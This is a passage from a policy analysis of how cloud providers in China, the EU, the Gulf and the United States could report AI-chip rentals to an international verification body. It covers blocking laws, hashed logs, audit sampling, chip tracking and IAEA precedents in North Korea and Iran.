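State secrets are a harder obstacle. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, forbids sending them abroad without approval. Officials decide what is secret, and they would almost certainly include a military institute's cloud rentals and might include the country's total computing power. Chinese bodies need both official approval and a confidentiality agreement to share secrets with foreign partners, so signing a treaty would not by itself release this information. Ministries can also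 list "important data", which normally needs a security assessment before it leaves China.

The rules on personal information matter less, because a cloud report would mostly name companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 repeats the Article 36 ban for personal data but allows transfers under the terms of a treaty. The law would matter mainly when an individual owned the customer company.

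China has relaxed a similar restriction before. Rules from 2009 reserved most inspections of overseas-listed Chinese companies' papers for Chinese regulators. In February 2023, six months after signing the agreement that let American inspectors read Chinese audit files, China replaced those rules and dropped the restriction.

### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

On 13 April 2026 the State Council issued Decree 835 on foreign laws that reach too far into Chinese affairs. According to the English text in Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. If they find it improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out. A Chinese company that needs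 to comply can apply for permission, which covers only a specified scope.

The penalties go well beyond the fines in the Data Security Law. According to an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the government can put foreign companies that help carry out a measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and stop people in China from sending them data. Chinese companies can also sue for their losses, and China's State Council has promised to guide and support such lawsuits.

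The American rule of November 2026 is an obvious candidate for China to declare improper, since Chinese officials have already called it long-arm jurisdiction. For example, an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia that wants more American chips must answer its supplier's questions about Chinese customers. If China declared the rule improper, Alibaba could answer and face penalties at home, or refuse and probably lose the chips. China's first response, as Global Times reported, was to threaten countermeasures without making such a declaration.

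Decree 835 would probably not prevent reports under a treaty that China had joined. When China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, Article 4 allows them to settle the matter through a treaty, diplomacy or consultations. The Commerce Ministry made a similar allowance on 2 May 2026. It ordered Chinese companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of dealing in Iranian oil, but added that the order did not affect China's international obligations, according to Reed Smith.

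The supply-chain rules leave similar room for a settlement. The Commerce Ministry's June 2026 procedures for investigations under Decree 834 allow it to end an investigation once a foreign state or international organisation has withdrawn the offending measure or agreed on a solution with China (translated by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade-security information, 2026).

Decree 834 could cause more trouble for inspectors working in China. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that Article 13 restricts foreign companies' collection of supply-chain information and directly conflicts with the checks that European and American laws require. In the Geopolitechs translation, however, the article applies to people who collect the information in violation of other Chinese rules. If a treaty and a Chinese statute authorised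 an inspector's visit, Article 13 should not apply, although a company might want written confirmation of this before admitting the inspector.

English translations usually render two different Chinese legal terms as "reciprocity". Article 36 uses *pingdeng huhui*, meaning equality and mutual benefit, as a basis for cooperation. Decree 835 uses *duideng*, meaning like for like. The same word appears in Article 26 of the Data Security Law, which lets China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data or data technology. If Washington failed to file its reports for a quarter, Chinese officials could therefore cite their own law for withholding theirs.

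### What Chinese providers already report

The Chinese government is building a national count of computing power. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities and at major computing companies by the end of the year, according to China Central Television (2026). The companies are to report in two batches through a national platform, and the ministry wants procedures for checking data quality. It plans to use the results to match the supply of computing power with demand.

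Local authorities collect more. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau invited computing suppliers to join a city platform, on condition that they report the type and scale of their computing power. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice on that year's energy inspections, also lists computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks among those to be inspected. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so 800 racks are 2 megawatts. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so a facility of that size could run roughly 1,500 H100s.

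These schemes measure capacity, and their published descriptions do not mention customers or the data centres that Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run abroad. Chinese providers have customers' names because the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to check users' real identities since 2017. The ministry would have to order companies to combine those names with the capacity data and extend the count to the data centres abroad. Both are administrative tasks that Beijing could carry out quickly if it wanted to.

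### The European Union

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centres in the EU to report every year to a European database if their computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. The reports cover the data centre's owner and operator, installed power, energy and water use, data traffic and server capacity. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 500 kilowatts would run about 385 H100s, so the directive covers sites half the size of the one that would trigger the American licensing rule. It exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection, and the European Commission publishes only totals.

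The energy reports do not list customers, but the EU's AI Act requires some of them to identify themselves. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. This applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. The Commission may therefore know that a company trained a large model, but not where. A cloud provider would know the location of the chips, though not the size of the run.

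Two EU laws restrict what a provider can send abroad. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Under Article 48, courts and officials in the EU can recognise a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over such data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the GDPR's other grounds for transfers still apply. The GDPR does not protect companies' own details, so it would affect reporting on individual owners and contact people more than reporting on the number of chips.

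Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU and is more important for cloud reports. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing that data when access would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an agreement with the EU or a member state. Without one, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate, for example by linking them to particular suspects, and allows a court there to hear the provider's objections. A demand for a quarterly list of all large Chinese customers would almost certainly fail this test.

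A French law of 1968 forbids people in France to give foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm the country's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests, "subject to treaties or international agreements". The law has already affected OVHcloud, a French cloud company. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for account data that OVHcloud held in France, Britain and Australia. French officials told the company that the police had to use the mutual legal assistance treaty instead, but an Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025.

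An American company in Europe may be in a weaker position than OVHcloud. In June 2025 Microsoft France's head of legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval, though he added that this had never happened. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether Washington might obtain an American provider's European records before the verification body did.

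A treaty could remove these European obstacles, though neither Article 32 nor Article 48 quite fits a verification body. Both refer to demands from a "third country", and an international organisation is not a country. The simplest solution would be for the EU to require the report under its own law. Nuclear operators already work this way. They report their material to the Commission, which passes the accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement signed in 1973.

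Ratifying an agreement to verify military rivals' computing power could be slow in the EU. The EU can legislate on cloud companies because they sell across its internal market, but its treaties leave national security to each member state. The agreement would involve both, so the EU and its 27 members might all have to ratify it. A planned Cloud and AI Development Act could contain the reporting duty. But when the Commission announced the law in April 2025, its main aim was to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and requiring reports on customers might discourage the investors it wants to attract.

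### The Gulf

The largest AI providers in the Gulf are so close to the state that a government could order a report without much legislation. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and its president's brother, chairs G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman.

Existing law there concentrates on personal data and security. Saudi rules require the largest cloud providers to register with the communications regulator, tell it where their data centres are and report serious security breaches. The kingdom's personal-data law allows transfers abroad that fulfil an obligation under an agreement it has joined. The Emirati law of 2021 also allows transfers under international agreements on data protection, but it does not apply in free zones with their own data laws, such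 as Dubai's financial centre. A treaty would therefore probably lift the restrictions on personal data. Both countries punish the disclosure of state secrets, and the law is unlikely to protect a provider that reports a government customer without permission.

Washington can require reports from Gulf providers through chip licences. The November rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. One of them, Country Group D:4, includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule also ended BIS's programme for approving data centres in advance, according to Katten, so Gulf providers have one fewer way to avoid individual licences.

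In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports name customers. If they do, the US may already receive much of the information a treaty would require, while China receives none of it.

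G42's own staff would enter the customers and chip-hours in a Gulf report, so an error or false entry in Microsoft's files would not automatically appear in it. But G42 would also know that a large Chinese customer could endanger its next American licence, which would give it a reason to report no Chinese customers even if it had some. A report that did name a large Chinese customer would be more believable, because G42 would be harming itself by filing it.

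Chinese officials could say that Washington was trading chips for the evidence. American officials also have reason to be suspicious, because G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, though in late 2023 it said it was phasing out their equipment to keep its American partners. Chinese providers operate in the region too. Alibaba Cloud helped to found a Saudi joint venture with the state-controlled telecoms company stc, and Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. If each country collected reports on the data centres in its territory, Riyadh would handle reports from Chinese, American and Saudi companies while trying to stay on good terms with both Beijing and Washington.

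A Gulf company may also be able to confirm only part of an American record. In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity in the UAE, to be supplied by Khazna, a G42 subsidiary. Khazna would know how much electricity Microsoft's halls used, which could help show whether thousands of chips ran during a particular month, but it would not know which Microsoft customers had rented them.

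### The United States

American cloud providers have no general duty to report their foreign customers, and the rules proposed in 2024 would have created only part of one. Besides the customer-identification rule, the Commerce Department proposed that September that companies with computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, report to it every quarter. The proposal would have covered domestic companies, but it depended on the Biden order that Trump revoked.

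US privacy law would do little to stop a provider from reporting to an international body. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids cloud companies to disclose what customers store, but it lets them give records about customers to anyone except a "governmental entity", which it defines as a US federal, state or local body. Amazon could therefore tell an international body, without a court order, how many chip-hours a customer had used, but it would usually need the customer's consent or a legal demand before telling the Commerce Department. Its contracts with customers might still forbid both disclosures.

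Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers to China of bulk sensitive personal data, such as health and financial records, and of data related to the US government. It exempts transfers that federal law or certain international agreements require. A list of companies and their chips would seldom fall under the rule, but usage data from a federal agency's account might.

The lack of a strong blocking law does not mean that a treaty would make American providers report. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, though a president can instead submit an agreement to both houses for ordinary majorities. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a treaty binds people inside the United States only if it is written to take effect by itself or Congress passes a law to implement it. Such a law would have to do several things:

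- oblige providers to report, including on domestic customers if China insisted on them;
- let officials pass on confidential business information;
- exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so that competitors could not request them;
- limit what export-control and sanctions officials could do with the names.

Even if Congress passed a law requiring providers to report, officials might later narrow it. In 2021 Congress required most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. If a cloud law gave officials similar freedom, they could exempt American customers and keep the duty to report Chinese ones, without another vote in Congress.

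In Shenzhen, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, so he would have little reason to ask for a reporting law. The Remote Access Security Act, the export-control bill before Congress, would not make American companies report to anybody abroad. Congress might see a reporting law as a way to catch Chinese companies, then lose interest once it learned that American developers would appear in the same reports.

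### How far a government could dictate a report

The provider's home government could tell it what to report, and Chinese law gives Beijing strong means of doing so. Article 35 of the Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Companies cannot appeal against national security reviews of data handling. The state also appoints the top managers of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, the three state-owned telecoms operators, which run large cloud businesses.

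In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The following month China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The penalty was mild, and the case concerned a software flaw rather than a false report. But a Chinese provider that had to choose between its ministry and a verification body would take the case into account.

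None of these laws requires companies to submit false figures. Beijing could also accept accurate reports on most customers, since a fabricated report would have to match invoices, electricity use and the customer's own accounts. It would be easier to tell a provider to omit a few customers on grounds of state secrecy.

Washington could do the same. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and officials would expect them to leave classified work out of an international report. The government can also forbid a provider to reveal a surveillance order, so an American company might not be allowed to explain why a customer's record was incomplete. Washington has also gained influence over companies through ownership, taking a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

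American companies have more room than Chinese ones to resist their government openly. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over orders that stopped it from telling customers about government searches, and it dropped the case the next year after the department promised to use such orders more sparingly. Also in 2016, Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI withdrew its demand after finding another way in. There is no comparable public record of a Chinese cloud company defeating a security agency in court. But Microsoft and Apple were protecting their customers against the American government. If that government ordered a company to leave an American military project out of a report to China, the order would suit both the company and its customer, so neither would have much reason to sue.

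A treaty could make such omissions visible by letting a government withhold a customer's name but not the size of its rental. A provider running 100,000 chips might report 10,000 as secret, and the other side could object if that share later grew to 40%. The rule would work only if the provider reported its total honestly, and a government willing to dictate names could also dictate the total.

The table compares the four jurisdictions.

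| | What providers already report at home | Main obstacle to sending it abroad | Would a treaty remove it? | Who could influence the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Computing capacity, with national monitoring due by the end of 2026 | Article 36 of the Data Security Law; state secrecy | Mostly, if Beijing gives standing approval, but secrets need separate permission | Beijing, through security law, licences and ownership |
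| European Union | Energy use and server capacity of sites from 500 kilowatts | Article 32 of the Data Act; Article 48 of the GDPR; national laws such as France's | Yes, most safely with an EU law | The provider's home government, including Washington for American companies |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Locations and security breaches in Saudi Arabia; unpublished reports under US chip licences | Personal-data law; state secrecy | Probably, for personal data | The ruling families, and Washington through chip licences |
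| United States | Nothing general about foreign customers | Few legal barriers for company records, but no duty to report | Only if Congress also passes a law | Washington, through secrecy orders, contracts and export controls |

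## Checking that a company's records are genuine and complete

A report can be wrong even when national law lets the provider make it. The company may have altered or omitted records, and so may the government that passed them on. For example, if an American provider in Johor rents 3,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and the verification body receives the record through Washington, either the provider or the US government could have altered it.

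The provider might have entered 700 chips instead of 3,000, which would keep the rental below the American licensing threshold. American officials might have changed 3,000 to 30,000. More plausibly, they might have sent the March record, when the developer had 3,000 chips, and withheld the April record, when it returned them. Or the provider might have submitted nothing about this customer.

| Fault | Check most likely to find it | What the check can miss |
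|---|---|---|
| The company enters a false figure | Random audits against contracts, payments and meter readings | A single false record in a long list |
| The government alters or selects records | Fingerprints that the company lodged in advance | Pressure on the company before it lodged them |
| Somebody leaves a record out | An independent total, such as chip deliveries or electricity use | Small omissions, and chips that moved after delivery |

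### Fixing the records in advance

A provider can make later changes to its log detectable by giving the verification body a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the log before anyone disputes an entry. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long under the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one digit in the file produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string or to construct a second file with the same string.

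The procedure could run as follows:

1. At the end of each month the provider writes one line per rental in a fixed format and adds a long random number to each line.
2. It computes the hash of every line.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains.
4. It sends that last hash, and the number of lines in the log, to the verification body, which records the date.
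5. If a line matters later, the provider discloses the line, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the last one. The verification body does the calculation and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

For a log of 1,024 lines, the provider would disclose one line and ten hashes and keep the other 1,023 lines secret. Without the random numbers, a competitor could guess an entry, such as Tencent renting 15,000 B200s in Osaka, hash it and see whether it matched.

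If American officials changed 3,000 chips to 30,000, the recalculated hash would not match. Leaving out April would be harder to detect, because each disclosed line would still pass. But the verification body would know that the provider had lodged a log for April and could ask for the developer's line. The provider could also sort each month's lines by customer number and disclose the numbers just before and after the developer's, to show that the log had no other line for that developer.

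A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the line since the provider lodged the hash. If the provider entered a false figure of 700 on 31 March, the hash will still match. The provider could also keep a second, accurate log for its own use. It should therefore lodge its hashes every month, before it knows which customers will cause a dispute, and send them straight to the verification body, since a ministry that handled them first could demand changes. A provider that finds an honest mistake in its March log in May could add a correcting line to the May log and leave the March log unchanged.

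Customers can check some entries themselves. If the provider shows each customer its own entry when it lodges the log, a Chinese developer that rented 3,000 chips can complain at once if the log lists 30,000. It would have less reason to complain if the log listed 700. This protects Chinese companies against exaggeration, which should make the system more attractive to Beijing, but it does little for a government worried about concealment.

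### How many records to check

Finding entries that were false from the start requires comparing them with other evidence, and an auditor could use the contract, the invoices, the network plan and the provider's bank statements. At about $2.80 an hour for each H100, the 2,300 chips missing from the false entry would bring in about $4.6 million in a 30-day month, and a provider that reported only 700 chips would have to explain that money some other way. The chip supplier's file on the data centre's customer checks may also contain an older copy of the customer's details that the provider doesn't control.

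The auditor can check a random sample of the records. If 5% of the submitted records are false, each record picked at random has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that 59 are all true is 0.95^59, or about 5%. Checking 59 records therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, whether the list has 2,000 records or 200,000. A short list needs fewer checks. If five records in a list of 100 are false, 45 checks give the same chance.

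Rarer faults need far more checks.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the auditor always recognises a false record when checking one. If 5% of the records are false and the forgeries fool the auditor half the time, an auditor who checks 59 records has only about a 78% chance of catching at least one false record, and must check 119 to restore the chance to 95%.

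A clean sample also does little to rule out a single large lie. One false record among 1,000 could conceal a rental of 15,000 chips, and 59 checks would probably miss it. Since only a few dozen companies may rent enough chips to matter, the verification body could check every large rental and sample the rest. Financial auditors often sample large entries more often than small ones, but this works badly against understatement, because a rental of 15,000 chips recorded as 500 looks small. The verification body should also choose its sample after the provider has submitted its hashes, so that the provider cannot correct the chosen records before submitting them.

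### Finding records that nobody submitted

Suppose a provider has 200 large rentals and submits accurate records for 190 of them. An auditor could check all 190 and find nothing wrong. The auditor would need a total from another source to notice that ten are missing.

Chip deliveries could help show whether a provider's records are complete. If manufacturers have delivered 20,000 chips to a data centre, the provider should be able to account for all of them. If it reports 15,000 chips rented, 3,000 in its own use and 500 broken or returned, 1,500 remain unexplained. They may be idle, or a customer may be using them without appearing in any report.

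For the Johor site, exporters would have filed reports with BIS on shipments to the American provider, under the exemption that Morrison Foerster describes. Malaysia's planned import disclosures would give a second count of those shipments. The American count would be independent of the provider but not of the US government, so Chinese officials would have more reason to trust the Malaysian one. But if Malaysia copied its figure from the exporter's shipping papers, it would not be an independent check.

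Chips can also leave a site after delivery. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a site has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results are for US Commerce Department audits, that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Tencent reportedly leases about that many chips from Oracle in a single deal.

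Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill accepts site inspections, sworn company statements or signals that a chip sends when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that they were also the cheapest.

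The industry disagrees about whether the signals would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements, but never put that in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even a perfect location check would show only that 3,000 chips were in Johor, not which customer was using them.

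Electricity use gives a rougher total. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s running at full load draw 13 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add 20% to 40%, the whole site should draw 15.6 to 18.2 megawatts. A meter reading of 18 megawatts would fit about 9,900 to 11,500 chips, so inspectors could detect 5,000 hidden chips but could easily miss 1,000. A cloud provider would find this total hard to change because electricity companies keep their own bills, although the host government may own the electricity company.

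It may be unclear whether a provider or its customer is responsible for an omission. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using the provider's duty to report violations to decide. A provider should notice a violation on its own chips sooner than an international body would, so its failure to report could indicate that it was complicit. This inference would be unfair to a provider deceived by a convincing shell company, so auditors would have to consider what the provider's checks could reasonably have found.

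### Outside auditors and the extractive industries

Oil, gas and mining companies already have their payment records compared with those of governments. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which more than 50 countries have joined, companies disclose the taxes and royalties they have paid to a government, and the government discloses what it has received. The comparison is meant to make it harder for officials to steal some of the money.

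An outsider, called the independent administrator, reconciles the company's figures with the government's. EITI's *Guidance note 24* (2016) requires the administrator to apply international auditing standards and give an opinion on the result, including any discrepancies. EITI also requires an assessment of whether the payments and revenues undergo credible independent audits. Suppose a company reports royalties of $50 million and the ministry reports $42 million. The administrator might find that the ministry counted a $5 million payment in the following year, leaving $3 million unexplained.

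An administrator could treat cloud records the same way. If the American provider reported 3,000 chips and the Chinese developer told its own government 2,400, the administrator would ask both for their contracts and usage data. The gap might come from different dates, from a reseller, or from one side counting reserved chips and the other counting chips in use. Governments would then have to argue only about any difference the records didn't explain. The administrator would also receive the provider's files directly, so it could tell whether the US government had passed on all of them.

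Confidentiality need not prevent this. British tax law restricts what officials can disclose about a taxpayer, so the companies that took part in Britain's version of the scheme signed waivers. Cloud providers could put a similar waiver in their contracts with large customers, though a Chinese company might need Beijing's approval to sign it.

EITI's record gives modest support for outside reconciliation. Its own review, *Bridging the Gap* (2020), found that the administrators' procedures were broadly adequate to safeguard comprehensive and reliable data, with some caveats, but that the completeness of disclosures varied between reports. Reconciliation also fails when both sides leave out the same item. If a mining company bribes an official and neither records the payment, their books still agree. A cloud provider and a customer who both wanted to hide a rental could do the same, and only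 an independent total would reveal it.

The choice of auditor would matter more between rivals than inside one country. American inspectors found deficient audits by KPMG and PwC in 2022, so a well-known firm's name on a report does not guarantee a sound audit. Each side could appoint one firm, with both firms working from the same files. This would cost more but make a biased conclusion easier to spot.

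### Checking what the chips did

A rental record does not show what a customer did with the chips. Baker and colleagues examine how a state could check this without seeing the other side's models, data or code. Their RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 interviews with specialists. It covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a rental near the American licensing threshold would usually be too small to be covered.

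They divide the problem into checking that declared uses are accurate and compliant, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A rational cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the cheat would build the hidden data centre, and the whole system would catch cheating only about 30% of the time.

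To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat random parts of it on chips they trust and see whether the results approximately match. Researchers still need further tests to catch developers who invent results they never computed. Repeating a run also cannot show that the chips did nothing else, so Baker and colleagues would add power sensors. These could reveal undeclared work if the declared task took longer than it should or the chips drew more power than it needed. Alternatively, devices on the network could record random samples of the data that chips exchange, but the strongest versions would require companies to redesign hardware often packaged with the chips.

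The chips themselves could also sign a certificate of the code and data they ran. This would be the most precise method, since nobody would have to infer from outside what the chips did, but it depends completely on the chips' security.

Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers need no new hardware, so they could start before other checks. A secret training run might involve hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. But falsifying one rental record might take only an account manager and somebody in billing. A Chinese or American employee who reported a secret government project to an international body could also face prison, so both countries would need to protect such employees by law.

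Baker and colleagues think states could eventually gain confidence by combining these methods, but they expect that for now a determined state could circumvent the technical ones. Scher and Thiergart say verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even soon, with enough political will and some participation from the inspected countries. A treaty that limited only how many chips a company could rent would need much less of this technology than one that limited what the company trained, because inspectors could do most of the checking with chip counts, meters and audited records.

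### Why each side would distrust the other's hardware

A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe a certificate signed by an Nvidia chip. An American company designed the chip, and the manufacturer typically also decides which basic software the chip will accept. An American inspector would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips. Security features have often failed even without a hostile government involved. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, according to Baker and colleagues. Many hardware faults cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

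Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem, but the host country would worry about espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, published designs, and that the host scan every device, take some apart and keep them all off the internet. The inspecting side could supply and guard the computers that analyse sensitive data, while the host controls what information leaves the room.

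China raised such a suspicion about Nvidia in 2025. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export limits on China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). It asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors" and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

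Nvidia denied to AP that its chips had back doors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). It then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers. The company compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American project that offered strong encryption with government access and that researchers found to have fundamental flaws.

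Neither side settled the question. The regulator cited what Americans had said about Nvidia's technology, and the published accounts do not mention a test of an H20. Nvidia offered only its own denial, though it endorsed independent validation of products. Such validation would be difficult here because, according to Baker and colleagues, checking that a finished chip matches its published design is still an open research problem.

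Nvidia's later conduct has given Chinese officials more to cite. In 2025 it distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is also software, but it is no longer optional for some overseas providers. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would reveal a chip's location but would not let anyone disable it. But Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. That would be close to the remote control that the Chinese regulator alleged. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar lock as a verification tool, warn that a government could abuse it, and mention requiring several parties to approve its use.

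American tracking would cover less of China's computing power as Chinese developers switch to Chinese chips. According to Gulf News, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Electricity meters and physical counts would work on both American and Chinese chips without requiring anyone to trust the manufacturer.

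## How international bodies have treated evidence supplied by a rival state

A verification body that received an American company's records through Washington would have to decide how far to trust evidence from a government with a stake in the result. International inspectors and judges have faced the same decision in cases about weapons and wars, though never about computing power. Several bodies developed rules for handling such evidence, and some suffered serious consequences when they had none.

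### North Korea's waste sites

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel on a single occasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, took samples at the Yongbyon complex. Their composition suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. According to an IAEA account, inspectors often find such inconsistencies and normally clear them up. In this case they settled some minor ones, but the major ones remained after talks from the summer of 1992 to February 1993.

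American intelligence had meanwhile identified two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, from which inspectors could have worked out how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 officials showed satellite photographs to the 35 member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which had never received such a presentation before. A participant's recollections, published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, describe pictures of a waste area that had later been covered with earth, grass and trees.

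The Board backed a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the inspectors were relying on information from a hostile state. It refused the inspection and on 12 March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its inspection agreement by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against.

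North Korea's breach was its refusal to allow a visit. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* informed members of an "inability to verify" that the country had kept its material out of weapons. The Board therefore never had to rule on whether the American photographs proved that plutonium was missing. The photographs only had to justify a visit, and the agency's own samples also supported one.

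Outsiders could check some of the claims about North Korea with commercial satellite images. Researchers at King's College London bought images for £1,500 each and saw that the country had built extensively at Yongbyon's "radiological laboratory" between 1986 and 1990, Leonard Doyle reported in The Independent. The construction supported the suspicion that North Korea was separating plutonium, but it did not confirm the claim about the waste sites, which were different buildings.

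The IAEA kept its reputation but lost access. A week after the vote, its director general told North Korea that the IAEA would consider arrangements to protect any military secrets at the two sites, but North Korea did not respond immediately. It suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, and a 1994 agreement with Washington put off the inspection of the two sites for years. The inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

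### The Iran file

In 2005 the IAEA learned of documents about Iran that one member state had supplied. The agency did not name the state, but press reports identified it as the United States. The documents ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They described work on uranium, high explosives and fitting a new payload into a missile.

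The IAEA (2011) reports that its inspectors questioned the supplying state several times about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten other states supplied material, such as financial records and travel details. The agency added satellite images, published papers, its own inspection results and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran.

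Between February and May 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of the documents. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, which confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. The assessment focused on faults of form and format. Iran could hardly have done much more, because the IAEA had much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies.

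In the annex to its November 2011 report, the IAEA called its information on Iran "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources, was consistent on technical content, people and dates, and fitted what inspectors already knew. This judgement applied to the information as a whole, not to each document. A competent forger would also try to make the material consistent, and friendly intelligence services share information, so material supplied by ten governments may have come from fewer than ten sources.

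Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argues that the documents were forged. He cites a 2008 interview in which the nuclear analyst David Albright said that the office of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, considered them forgeries. He also says that Olli Heinonen, who ran the agency's inspections, never publicly said they were genuine. Porter's conclusion is contested, but the doubts he reports show why "credible" was a more careful word than "authentic".

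In July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's outstanding questions by 15 October. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports what it concluded about individual suspicions.

| Suspicion | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
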